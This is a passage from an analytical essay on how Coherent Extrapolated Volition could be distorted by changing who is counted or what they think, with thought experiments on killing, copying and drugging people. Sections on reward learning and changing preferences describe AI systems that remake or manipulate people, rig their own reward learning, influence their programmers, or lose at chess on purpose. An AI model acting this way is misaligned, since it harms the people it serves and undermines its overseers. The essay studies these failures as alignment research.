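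A stricter rule that counted a desire only if you chose it would exclude nearly every desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most ordinary adults, and most adults got their language, their manners and much of their conscience from other people without choosing them. Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, starts from everyday indoctrination and argues that what is wrong with it also explains what is wrong in more fanciful cases. Everyday indoctrination also seems the right starting point for a designer of CEV, since schools and states shape far more people than brain surgery does.

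Another approach is to ask what people can do with their values now, rather than where the values came from. Mele imagines Athena, who springs into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and desires. He thinks she might hold her values autonomously, despite having no history, because she can drop any of them if she wants to. By this standard, Ruth's upbringing was fine if it left her able to reconsider the river, and the chairman's schooling was not if it made obedience impossible to question. A machine could check by presenting a model of each person with many different arguments and experiences and seeing whether the value ever changed. But a mother's love for her children might not change either, and few people would want the machine to disregard it.

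The number of people manipulated matters. If a company alters four adults in a group of a hundred, the other ninety-six remember what those four were like and may want the machine to restore them. But when a government has run every school for two generations, hardly anyone remembers anything else. Historical tests and help from other people are weakest in this case, because almost everyone in the simulated society went to the same schools.

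### What the persuasion experiments measure

AI systems can change people's opinions by talking to them, though nobody can yet implant a wish to obey. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

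The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus. An AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21 pence over the control group, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

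Most of this had faded by September 2026, when the researchers went back to the participants and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but it covers a much longer period than the one or two months of earlier studies on conversations with AI.

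These experiments measured what people said about policies and what they did with a pound, not their extrapolated wishes, which no experiment can measure at present. Still, the way the AI persuaded people gives some idea of how much extrapolation would undo. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from how much information it produced. It averaged 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54, and when the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that also suggest AI persuades mainly through facts and evidence, with conflicting results on whether tailoring messages to the individual helps.

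CEV is best equipped to handle persuasion by information. Inaccurate claims moved people about as much as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when the AI was making things up, but CEV's "knew more" condition would correct the false claims. It would also supply true ones people hadn't heard, including any the AI had left out. The researchers couldn't tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that suits a particular person. Extrapolated people would consider all those arguments anyway. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, a shortcut that more time to think should expose.

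Even a shift as small as the remaining 1.9 points could matter if extrapolation did not undo it and the campaign reached everybody. Suppose, very roughly, that the 0-to-100 scale corresponds to the range from −1 to +1 in the toy example, so that one point is worth 0.02. A lasting shift of 1.9 points in all hundred people adds 100 × 0.038 = 3.8, which raises the total from −4 to −0.2, and the proposal narrowly fails. At the top of the confidence interval, 3.3 points, the total would be +2.6 and the proposal would pass. A manipulator who knew the date of the reading could do much better by campaigning the day before, because opinions would have no time to drift back.

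Temporary persuasion can also have permanent results. If an AI talks Ruth into taking the drug, it doesn't matter that she would have changed her mind by the following spring. These were also single conversations on each policy, between strangers, with adults who already had values of their own. Hackenburg and colleagues say that future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effects. We can infer very little from their results about a child who asks the same AI system for advice every day for fifteen years, and who might learn from it how to judge arguments as well as what to think about a policy.

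## Who gains from changing the people or their minds

The company that worked on Ruth wanted one proposal passed. Governments, religions, rival AI projects and even the machine that runs CEV might also want it to give a different answer. Yudkowsky considered the human part of this problem from the start. One of his aims was to avoid giving anyone alive today a motive to fight over the initial dynamic.

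Yudkowsky argues by having people imagine themselves in each other's places. He describes a man called Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Nobody else wants the programmers to listen to Dennis. You can't recommend yourself instead, because Yudkowsky deletes your name from your advice before reading it, so you can only recommend general policies. In a similar exercise, the al-Qaeda programmers ask what they would tell an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence and honestly feared getting it wrong. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he never would. They could tell him to distrust his present self, extrapolate a wiser one and include the whole world, but then they should take the same advice.

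Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether projects cautious enough to accept this argument would still have something to fight over. He worried less about technical details such as the program's random seed. Some seed might make you ruler of Australia, but nobody could tell which, so there would be little point in fighting over it. The list of people is different because anyone can guess roughly how the answer would change if their opponents were dead.

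### Tampering with the list

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, likes the principle that it shouldn't matter who runs the procedure, but he thinks Yudkowsky doesn't take it far enough. In *evhub's Shortform* on LessWrong, he points out that people could manipulate who is alive, for example by trying to extend the lives of only those whose values they like. He also dislikes how much depends on chance, such as who has just died or is about to be born, and he worries about a tyranny of the present over future people. He would decide who counts in a separate first step. But he doesn't think any of this matters much for work on AI today, because by the time it matters there will be superintelligent AI to defer to.

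Extending lives can change the answer without violence. Suppose the hundred people have to wait decades for the reading, and half of each group would normally die in that time. The proposal would fail, as it did after the epidemic. But if its backers paid for medicine that kept all sixty supporters alive, and did nothing for the others, it would pass, as it did after the flood. Everybody they treated would be grateful, and it would be hard to call this an attack.

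Martin Randall replied to evhub that evil people can already change who is alive through war and murder, and already have reasons to. He hoped the balance between attack and defence would hold until CEV runs, and thought humanity would probably be extinct if it didn't. Another commenter, Max H, said people seek power and spread their values whether or not anyone is planning a CEV. He warned that setting more of the rules in advance could backfire, because a powerful faction that disliked them would have a reason to take over first and change them.

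These motives are old, but a CEV could make the prize permanent. It could also make fighting less attractive than if one group were going to control the superintelligence. Suppose a faction expects an honest CEV to give it a fraction *v* of what it would get by seizing the machine, and expects nothing if it tries and fails. Ignoring the cost of the fight, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than *v*. If extrapolated wishes largely agree, *v* might be 0.9, and few factions could expect a 90% chance of success.

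Martín Soto, another participant, thought that the outcome might depend drastically on details of the procedure, even among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. The best future according to one version might be worth less than a tenth as much to another, at least for the parts of morality that care about scale. If *v* is only 0.1, a faction with a 15% chance of success has a reason to try. One commenter concluded that CEV was always a bad goal, because values will diverge and it will always matter who runs it. Whether CEV can give nobody a reason to fight, as Yudkowsky intended, therefore depends largely on how far people's extrapolated wishes converge.

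Changing the list of people is less ambitious than seizing the machine, but on most questions it would still take an enormous crime. If eight billion people divide as the hundred do, 800 million people are strongly opposed, and the 4.8 billion supporters have a combined weight of 480 million. The supporters would have to kill more than 320 million opponents to outweigh the rest. The islanders who want to keep their reef are in much more danger. The 5,000 builders have a combined weight of 500, so killing 501 of the 1,000 islanders would be enough, and a small militia could do that.

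An attacker also has to predict what his victims would have wanted after extrapolation. If today's opponents were equally likely to end up at −1 or +1, killing them would gain him nothing on average. If each had a 75% chance of ending up at −1 and a 25% chance of ending up at +1, he would have to kill two to get the same average effect as killing one who was certain to end up at −1.

An attacker's motive depends on what he expects extrapolation to produce, whether or not he is right. The al-Qaeda programmers expect everyone to accept Islam after enough reflection, so they have no reason to kill unbelievers before the AI reads their minds. Someone who doubts that others would come to agree with him does have a reason. Convergence therefore may not keep people safe, even if it means that killing them wouldn't change the result.

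### Politics before the machine exists

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the proposal neglected what happens before anybody switches the machine on. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he read Yudkowsky as saying that good and evil designers are equally likely to produce an unfriendly AI, so there is no point in political argument over the design. That seemed to leave only the hope that the Singularity Institute would finish first. Hibbard found this hard to imagine, given competitors such as Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten the Institute's staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. He said this happened to George Davida, a professor who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977.

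This reading is a little harsh. Yudkowsky argued that careless builders would cause the same disaster whatever their politics, and that well-funded researchers were far more likely than terrorists to do it first. But Hibbard is right that good intentions inside the project aren't enough. The argument about swapping places might persuade a programmer to be fair, but it wouldn't stop a government that seized the project from editing the list of people. Hibbard also noticed that if CEV finds no coherence and shuts itself down, it won't stop the next project from building something worse.

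He preferred a machine that recognises human happiness and unhappiness, combines everyone's into one value with heavy weight on future happiness, and learns what produces it. The machine and humanity would keep interacting, whereas he took CEV to compute a final collective volition in advance. His machine could respond as people changed, but it could also change people to raise this combined value.

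### The machine's own motive

Suppose a superintelligence can either serve people as they are or remake them to want something easy to provide, such as watching the same recorded sunset every day. Serving them scores 60 by their original wishes. Remaking them scores 100 by their new wishes but −80 by their original ones. If the superintelligence scores each plan by the wishes people would have afterwards, it remakes them, because 100 is higher than 60. If it scores both plans by their original wishes, it serves them as they are.

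Compromises between the two rules help only up to a point. Suppose the machine gives a weight *w* to the later wishes and 1 − *w* to the original ones. Serving people still scores 60, because their wishes stay the same. Remaking them scores

100*w* − 80(1 − *w*) = 180*w* − 80

which is more than 60 when *w* is above about 0.78. A machine that gave the original wishes a fifth of the weight would still remake everybody.

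An AI that aims to satisfy the wishes people had before it acted can't improve its score by giving them wishes that are easier to satisfy, because the new wishes don't count. It may still change people for other reasons.

### Learning that the learner can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when an AI that is still learning its goal can steer what it learns. A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes. A learning process assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given the full history of what the AI has done and seen.

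The process is *uninfluenceable* if it amounts to finding out a fact about the world. Each possible world then comes with its own reward function, or with fixed probabilities for several, and the AI only has to work out which world it is in:

P(*R* | history) = sum over worlds of P(*R* | world) × P(world | history)

Some reward-learning processes can be described so that the AI's actions affect how much it learns about the world, but not which reward function belongs to each possible world. A process that can't be described this way is *influenceable*. A process is *riggable* if the AI can change the average reward function it expects to end up with by acting differently.

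Their example is a child choosing between two careers by asking one parent, whose answer settles the matter. If the answer is "banker", the child goes on to get a reward of 10, but if it is "doctor", the reward is only 1, because banking is easier. What kind of learning this is depends on what the parents would say:

- If they certainly agree, but the child doesn't know on what, asking either one reveals the same fact. The process is uninfluenceable.
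- If the mother will certainly say banker and the father will certainly say doctor, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. The process is riggable.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The process is unriggable but still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the career depends on which of them the child asked.

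Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because learning a fact can't shift your expectations in a predictable direction. The reverse is not always true, as the last case shows. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that, given a large enough set of possible worlds, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, so the AI would behave identically under both.

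The matching reward functions can be strange, which makes that equivalence less reassuring. In the child's case, one matching function for the world where both parents say banker is one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues also describe an AI about to play chess. A coin toss decides which colour it plays, and it gets a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable, because either way there is a 50% chance of a reward for white's victory. But the AI will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

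Riggable learning is worse, because it can lead the child to a choice that scores lower whether the child wants to be a banker or a doctor. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whatever the career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. But if the child wants to be a banker, asking the father scores 10 and asking the mother scores 9, and if the child wants to be a doctor, the scores are 1 and 0.

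Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid containing the parents, some money and a stethoscope. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. An agent with the riggable process learned never to ask. Until it asked, half of its reward function was the banker's, so going straight for the money scored 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, which was the correct one, this scored −0.1. A machine with a riggable version of CEV could similarly put off reading people whose wishes it expected to be hard to satisfy.

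For CEV, the key distinction is between what people wanted before the machine acted and what they will want. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate a similar distinction with an envelope. An AI told to maximise the reward somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence what it learns, but one told to maximise the reward that will be there in an hour can write its own. You can also tell the AI to maximise the reward somebody would have written if you had never turned it on. It can still put a message in the envelope, but that message is no evidence of what the person would have written.

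Fixing the people and their minds at the start would not be enough if the machine also chose how to extrapolate them. The person at 0.48 ended at either 0 or 1, depending on which of two arguments came first. If satisfying people who end at 1 scores 100, and satisfying people who end at 0 scores 60, a machine that benefits from the higher score has a reason to present the upward argument first in its simulations, so that the person ends at 1. It could do this without influencing anyone in the real world. The builders would have to fix the order, or the rule for combining orders, without regard to which wishes are easiest to satisfy.

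One of Yudkowsky's safeguards could also cause trouble. He wanted the young AI to call a programmer when the extrapolation became too chaotic. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. An AI that can benefit from the programmer's correction has a reason to influence the programmer.

### People who change anyway

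People's wishes also change for ordinary reasons, and an AI that ignored this could serve them badly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and help her order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging healthy habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

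Carroll and colleagues represent a person's state of mind by θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ, so the designer must decide which θ's reward function to use when evaluating those actions. In their main example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob never wants to see conspiracy content, even if he comes to believe in it, while the converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he stops believing.

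Suppose the AI scores each moment by what Bob thinks at that moment. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so converting him yields a positive total from the third step. The two plans above behave similarly if 60, 100 and −80 are yearly scores and remaking people takes a year. Over *n* years, serving people scores 60*n* and remaking them scores −80 + 100(*n* − 1). Serving leads by 240 to 220 after four years, but remaking leads by 320 to 300 after five.

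Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with two states of mind and an irreversible change. A machine that plans far enough ahead will change the person if the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which gets attention now but loses the user's trust later.

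If the AI scores everything by Bob's initial wishes, it has no direct incentive to change them. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned his wishes, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will pull him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition gets him to write poetry, and keeps encouraging him after he finds that he hates being a poet. The AI changes what Derek wants as a side effect of giving him what he originally wanted.

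CEV is one of their examples of a *privileged reward*, where the designer picks one standard and judges everything by it. They see nothing wrong with this if the standard is good, but think that a good standard is hard to choose and that an AI serving it can still move people away from it. CEV should do better than initial wishes in both examples. If Derek knew what a poet's life would be like for him, he might drop the ambition. If Bob knew that the conspiracies were false, he might stop wanting to see them. But if somebody had also changed how Bob judges evidence, extrapolation might make him hold his beliefs more firmly.

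Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Under one of the most cautious, the AI may act only if every state of mind the person could reach rates the plan at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rule permits only inaction. If doing nothing scores 0, the rule also forbids remaking people, because their original selves score that plan at −80. But it may also forbid serving people as they are, because the remade people, who would exist only if the AI created them, might hate that plan.

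The scores alone can't show which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues note that the same scores can fit a case where the change seems desirable, such as a good education. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral judgements shift over time. Some shifts may be authentic and others only noise, and a system can't tell whether to follow a person's earlier or later judgements without understanding what caused the shift.

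*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead limits how far a system may change people, using *meta-preferences* about how much it may shift their preferences or beliefs and whether it may shape what they come to care about. Alice could have used such limits to rule out the soothing in advance. They would help Ruth less, because a company that could implant a wish to obey could presumably also implant a meta-preference permitting that change.

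The AI that changes people need not be the one that later runs CEV. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of its users' preferences through long interaction. A company might train an assistant to do this only to sell more of something. If a CEV machine read the users' minds ten years later, the resulting wishes would look like the users' own. The machine would have had no motive to create those wishes, but it would still have to decide whether to count them.

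### Predicting a future that the machine will shape

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to check whether anything in the present threatens parts of the future that people will come to value. But the machine running CEV would be one of the main forces shaping that future. Its actions would affect what people come to value, and it would choose those actions based on its prediction of what they will value. Yudkowsky was still thinking about what order to evaluate these in to avoid an infinite recursion, and he left the problem unsolved.

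Suppose *x* is the share of people's everyday decisions that the machine makes for them, from 0 to 1. Suppose also that people who get used to a share *x* come to want a share of 0.2 + 0.5*x*. If the machine's first guess is 0, it predicts that they will want 0.2. People used to 0.2 will want 0.3, people used to 0.3 will want 0.35, and the predictions approach 0.4. At 0.4, people want the share they already have. Every first guess leads to 0.4, so the recursion does no harm.

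The first guess matters more if people tend to go to extremes. Suppose those who get used to *x* come to want 3*x*² − 2*x*³, the curve that earlier had endpoints at 0 and 1. Any first guess below 0.5 leads the machine to make no decisions for people, and any guess above 0.5 leads it to make all of them. Both predictions would come true, so checking whether people are happy with the result can't show which was right. Some cases may never settle. If people always come to want 1 − *x*, a first guess of 0.2 leads to 0.8, then back to 0.2.

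When there are two endpoints, the machine may again have a motive to change people. If it scores itself by their later wishes, and making all their decisions scores higher than making none, it should start with a guess above 0.5. One way to prevent this is to let people as they were before the machine acted judge between the two futures, so that the judges are the same whichever future it brings about. Their extrapolated selves could learn what each future would be like, including how content its inhabitants would be, and say which they preferred.

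Another way to avoid the circularity is to ask what people would come to value if the machine never acted. But, as Carroll and colleagues point out for a similar objective, the AI can then no longer help people improve their values beyond what they would have reached without it. Without the machine, some other AI might also kill everybody, leaving no later wishes to consult.

The machine can regain a motive to change people if it later reads their minds again. Yudkowsky expected CEV to turn gradually into direct voting as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. If the machine's goal is to carry out the original people's extrapolated wishes, and they want a fair handover to later voters, it gains nothing by making those voters easy to please. But if its goal becomes satisfying whatever people vote for, it does gain by this, and by then it may have been shaping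 the voters for years. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about relearning people's wishes from time to time, since Bob may ask to stay as he is once the AI has converted him.

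## Fixing the list of people and their minds in advance

If the machine reads people's minds only once, at a moment that has already passed, nobody can change its answer by changing those minds afterwards. The builders could put a date in the definition of CEV, so that the machine extrapolates everyone who was alive at, say, noon Greenwich time on 1 January 2027. Martin Randall suggested a fixed moment like this in his reply to Hubinger, partly because a machine that had to start again after each birth or death might never finish. About four people are born and two die every second.

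### Names and states of mind

The builders could record only who is alive at noon, or they could also record what is in each person's mind. Suppose they list only the names of the hundred people. At one o'clock, the proposal's backers make 41 copies of a weak supporter, but the machine ignores the copies because they aren't on the list. The backers then drown five opponents. The machine has no minds to read for those five names, so the total is +1, as it was after the flood. Drugging the opponents would also work, because Ruth stays on the list after the drug dulls her love of the river.

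A record of everyone's mind at noon, or *snapshot*, would defeat all of these attacks:

| What the builders fix | Copies made later | Opponents killed later | Opponents drugged later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Count | Don't count | Count as drugged |
| Names | Don't count | Count only if the machine can find out what they wanted | Count as drugged |
| Names and minds | Don't count | Count as before | Count as before |

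Nobody can take a complete reading of one living human brain, let alone eight billion at the same moment. The builders could make rougher models from interviews and questionnaires, but people can lie. An opponent who would really end up at −0.3 could describe feelings that make the machine predict −1. The builders would also have to keep the records safe until the machine existed. They could publish a short digital fingerprint of the whole archive, which would reveal any later change but couldn't restore deleted files.

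A snapshot also leaves out changes for the better. Facts that people learn after noon are no loss, because extrapolation supplies them anyway. But suppose someone was at 0.48 when the snapshot was taken, on the scale where views below 0.5 end at 0, and a year of looking after a sick parent then moved them to 0.52. They may think that the year taught them what matters. Extrapolation would still start from 0.48 and move towards 0, just as it would if a propagandist had changed their views.

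### Before or after the date

Announcing the date in advance gives attackers a deadline. Dr Evil would have to finish his copies by noon, and the militia would have to reach the islanders by the same time. Neither would gain anything by acting later, so the danger would be concentrated in the months before.

The builders could instead take the reading without warning, at a random moment in the next ten years. This would work well against persuasion that wears off. If a campaign's effect lasts a month, a single campaign has about a 1 in 120 chance of being in effect when the reading is taken. But killing an opponent, or implanting a lifelong wish in someone, at the end of the first month would have a 119 in 120 chance of affecting the reading.

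A past date is much harder to exploit. Suppose the builders choose the day before Yudkowsky published his proposal in 2004. Nobody had any reason to kill or indoctrinate people that day to influence CEV. However, more than a billion of the people alive then have died, and hardly any left enough information to model their minds. The survivors are more than twenty years older. They can describe what they used to want, but people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

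Choosing a past date gives attackers a reason to tamper with the evidence. The company could burn the letters in which Ruth described the river, or forge others in which she complained about it. An attacker could also invent people, for example by adding 41 convincing supporters to a remote district's records so that they appear on the list of everyone alive in 2004. The swindler in Gogol's novel *Dead Souls* exploits records in a similar way. He buys serfs who have died since the last census, because they still exist on paper and he can borrow money against them.

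The builders might also be tempted to compare the answers from 1990, 2004 and 2015 and keep the one they prefer. Yudkowsky called this kind of searching gerrymandering. The builders could avoid it by committing to a rule before they know any of the answers, such as using the moment construction of the machine began.

### How much a machine could reconstruct

Yudkowsky thought that very rough models of today's individuals, made from very little information, might be enough to predict some aspects of what humanity wants. The same could be true of the dead. After the flood, suppose the machine knows only that the five drowned people lived beside the river, and that 80% of people there strongly opposed the proposal while the rest weakly supported it. Its best estimate for each of the five is

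0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.78

Together the five dead people contribute −3.9, lowering the total from +1 to −2.9. The proposal would fail even if the machine assigned each of them only a 28% chance of having been an opponent. A crude guess about the dead can therefore be good enough, at least when many people like them are still alive, but it would miss anything peculiar to one of them, such as an attachment to a particular bend in the river.

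This estimate gives full weight to uncertain wishes, although Yudkowsky wanted them to count for less. Under his rule, a murderer would further reduce the victims' influence by destroying their letters and photographs, because any estimate of their wishes would be less certain.

A living person whose mind somebody has altered leaves much better evidence. The machine could study Ruth's brain, talk to her sister and find out which drug the company used. If the drug halves a person's love for a place, and Ruth's is now 0.5, the machine can work out that it used to be 1. But if the drug brings everyone down to 0.2, her earlier love could have been 0.3 or 1, and the machine would have to rely on what she did and said before. If the company had kept her away from the river since childhood, there might be no such evidence.

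Reconstructing the dead in detail also raises a moral problem. A model of a dead woman accurate enough to show what she would want might itself be a conscious person, created to answer a question. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid creating people this way. He accepted that this might make the machine's predictions about individuals less accurate, but hoped it could still predict a whole population. Predictions about a population are less useful for the dead, because a detailed model of one person is needed when a guess based on the population fails.

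### Everyone born afterwards

Around 130 million people are born each year. If the builders took the snapshot in 2027 and ran the machine thirty years later, more than a third of the people then alive would be missing from the snapshot even though, unlike the dead, they would be affected by the result.

Randall thought that the listed people's wishes about later generations should be enough to prevent radical injustice, although the result might not be perfectly fair. Parents are probably better trustees for their children than survivors are for the enemies they defeated. Still, parents have often wanted their children to keep a religion or marry within a group, and extrapolation might not remove every such wish.

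The builders could use the snapshot to decide only urgent matters, such as how to prevent extinction, and leave the rest to whoever is alive later. But the later population would need its own rules, and anyone able to manufacture voters would again have a reason to do so. The builders could also protect newcomers without giving them votes, for example by forbidding the machine to harm anyone born after the snapshot. Copying minds wouldn't affect such a rule, because it doesn't depend on how many there are, but the builders would have to decide for themselves what counted as harm.

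### One person and an unlimited computer

The builders would have far fewer records to keep if the goal referred to one person. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2012) worked out such a goal. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling a machine how to find out what is good instead of telling it directly. As far as Christiano knew, his design was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control AI.

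The design works roughly as follows:

1. The builders collect data about one person, including brain scans.
2. The definition searches through possible models of a mind for one that explains the data.
3. It places that model in an imagined environment with an unlimited computer, where the person can think for centuries.
4. The person eventually outputs a number.
5. The real machine tries to make that number as high as possible.

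A machine in our world can affect a number that somebody outputs in an imaginary one. The imagined person has enough computing power to simulate our world, including the machine, and can choose the number according to what the machine does. The person can give a high number if the machine cures diseases and a low one if it tortures people.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this definition to asking how many primes there are below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. The question has an exact answer, although nobody could count all those primes. Similarly, the machine could try to predict the result of centuries of simulated thought without having to run the simulation, and it might soon guess that the person would object to torture.

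One critic in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the design, doubted that the machine would guess even that its goal involved a human being. Suppose the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain scans, a short code that nobody can practically turn back into the original data. The definition could still pick out the same person and the same number by trying every possible set of data until one matched the code. But a machine that knew only the definition couldn't tell that a person was involved. Christiano hoped that the machine would learn what it needed by watching people or asking them. The objection still shows that a definition can identify the right goal without giving the machine any idea what that goal is.

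The machine might seize the world's resources to work out the answer. Insensitivity to deaths is a drawback here, because if the machine killed everyone on its first day, the number it was trying to maximise would still be defined in the same way. Only a correct guess about what the imagined person would think of the killing could stop the machine.

Another worry was that if the imagined person simulates the machine, the machine might influence them to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. One participant replied that the imagined process should take no input and ignore the machine, at least until the people inside knew how to simulate it safely.

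The imagined person might also change for the worse. One reader pointed out that if you locked someone up for life to answer one obvious question, such as whether to cure a patient's cancer, they might go mad or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano answered that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. He agreed that their values could change in other ways. For example, someone who realised that they were only hypothetical might start to care much more about hypothetical people. Another critic thought it was far too much for one person to recreate other people, organise a society and keep their own values steady in the meantime.

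After step 1, nobody can change the goal by killing, copying or manipulating anyone, including the person whose brain the builders scanned. The drawback is that the extrapolation base contains only that person. They could use the computer to consult simulations of everyone else, but only if they wanted to. Before step 1, an attacker could change humanity's future by drugging just that person.

Christiano later moved towards defining values by what real people eventually conclude, with AI keeping them safe without interfering in their deliberation. One reason was that a machine able to take power might still be unable to reason about his earlier, more abstract definition. The later approach is easier for a machine to follow, but its answer again depends on who survives and who influences them while they deliberate.

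### A day that can be replayed

In 2022, Tamsin Leake, another AI safety researcher, began publishing a related design called the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). It refers to a real person at a real time, so it doesn't need a brain scan.

Suppose the builders hire Nina. One morning, a computer gives her a long file of random data, called the question, and she has until evening to write another file, called the answer. The question is so long that nothing else in the universe should match it by chance, so a mathematical definition can use it to pick out that computer on that morning.

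The AI's goal requires it to imagine a different file in place of the question, then work out how the rest of Nina's day would have gone and what she would have written. If the new file contains the question of what a superintelligence should aim at, Nina can't answer it in a day, but she can write down her progress and request another run in which her notes replace the question. In the next run, she wakes up on the same morning, finds the notes and carries on. About 36,500 runs would give her a century of work, although in each run she would remember only her life up to that morning. Eventually she, or someone she asks for help during the day, writes down a goal in mathematical form, and the AI pursues it.

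Nina's day is over when the AI starts, so the AI can find out more about what she would have written but can't change it. Killing, copying or brainwashing her the next day would not change the goal. But if somebody had drugged her coffee on the morning of the original day, she would start every one of the 36,500 days drugged, and the notes would have to be good enough for her to notice.

QACI assumes that there is a definite answer to what Nina would have done with a different file, and that the AI can find the right file in its description of the universe rather than a backup or a copy in a simulation. Mistakes could also build up in the notes, because Nina can't remember why she wrote them. Like Christiano's design, QACI puts one person, or whoever that person can reach in a day, in charge of working out what everyone wants.

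### Agents who could have stopped the AI

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed a design called PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), which gives the AI a way to find the people it should serve. A *precursor* is an agent that could have prevented the AI from running by behaving differently. For example, the programmer who switched the AI on is a precursor, because she could have left it off.

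Many agents might pass this test, including some that nobody wants to put in charge, so the classification step selects the ones that count as users. The AI then works out what each user wants from how that user behaves, or would behave in other situations. Roughly speaking, a goal is a good explanation if it is simple and the user serves it far better than someone acting at random would. The score is

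2^(−length of the goal's description in bits) ÷ (share of random behaviours that serve the goal at least as well)

Suppose Ruth spends every weekend clearing litter from the river. The goal "keep the river clean" takes 10 bits to describe, and only one random behaviour in a million would serve it as well as hers does, so its score is about 977. The goal "take a lot of exercise" takes only 6 bits, but one random behaviour in a thousand would serve it as well as hers does, so its score is about 16. Because the first score is much higher, the AI concludes that she probably cares about the river.

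PreDCA excludes copies made after the AI started running, because they could not have prevented it. It should also exclude Dr Evil's archive, because its trillion emulations have never run and so could not have prevented the AI either. Killing or altering a precursor afterwards doesn't change what that person was like before. But PreDCA relies on how people behaved before the AI was running, so earlier changes to them still count. If the company had already implanted in Ruth the wish to obey its chairman, she would spend her weekends doing what he said, and obedience would get the high score.

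The design assumes that the AI can recognise agents in a physical description of the world and tell what each of them could have prevented. Its test for who counts is also morally strange. A six-month-old baby could not have stopped the AI, and perhaps neither could an islander who had never seen a computer. Anyone excluded this way would depend on how much the users cared about them, as everyone outside CEO-CEV depends on the chief executive. Adding them in a classification step would require some reason other than their being precursors.

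### Settling who counts before anything else

Hubinger's proposal is to run CEV twice. The first run is on the people alive at the time, and only determines which possible minds count as human. The second run is on everyone in that class, which could include people who died recently, people about to be born and people who exist only in other quantum branches, where history went differently. Killing someone wouldn't remove them from the class, because membership wouldn't depend on being alive.

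In the flood example, the 95 survivors would first decide whether the five drowned people count. If they said yes, and the machine could model the dead accurately, the total would return to −4. However, the survivors' extrapolated selves would have all the machine's information, including how the second stage would end in either case. Deciding the question first therefore wouldn't make them impartial, because a supporter who cares enough about the proposal would have a reason to leave the dead out.

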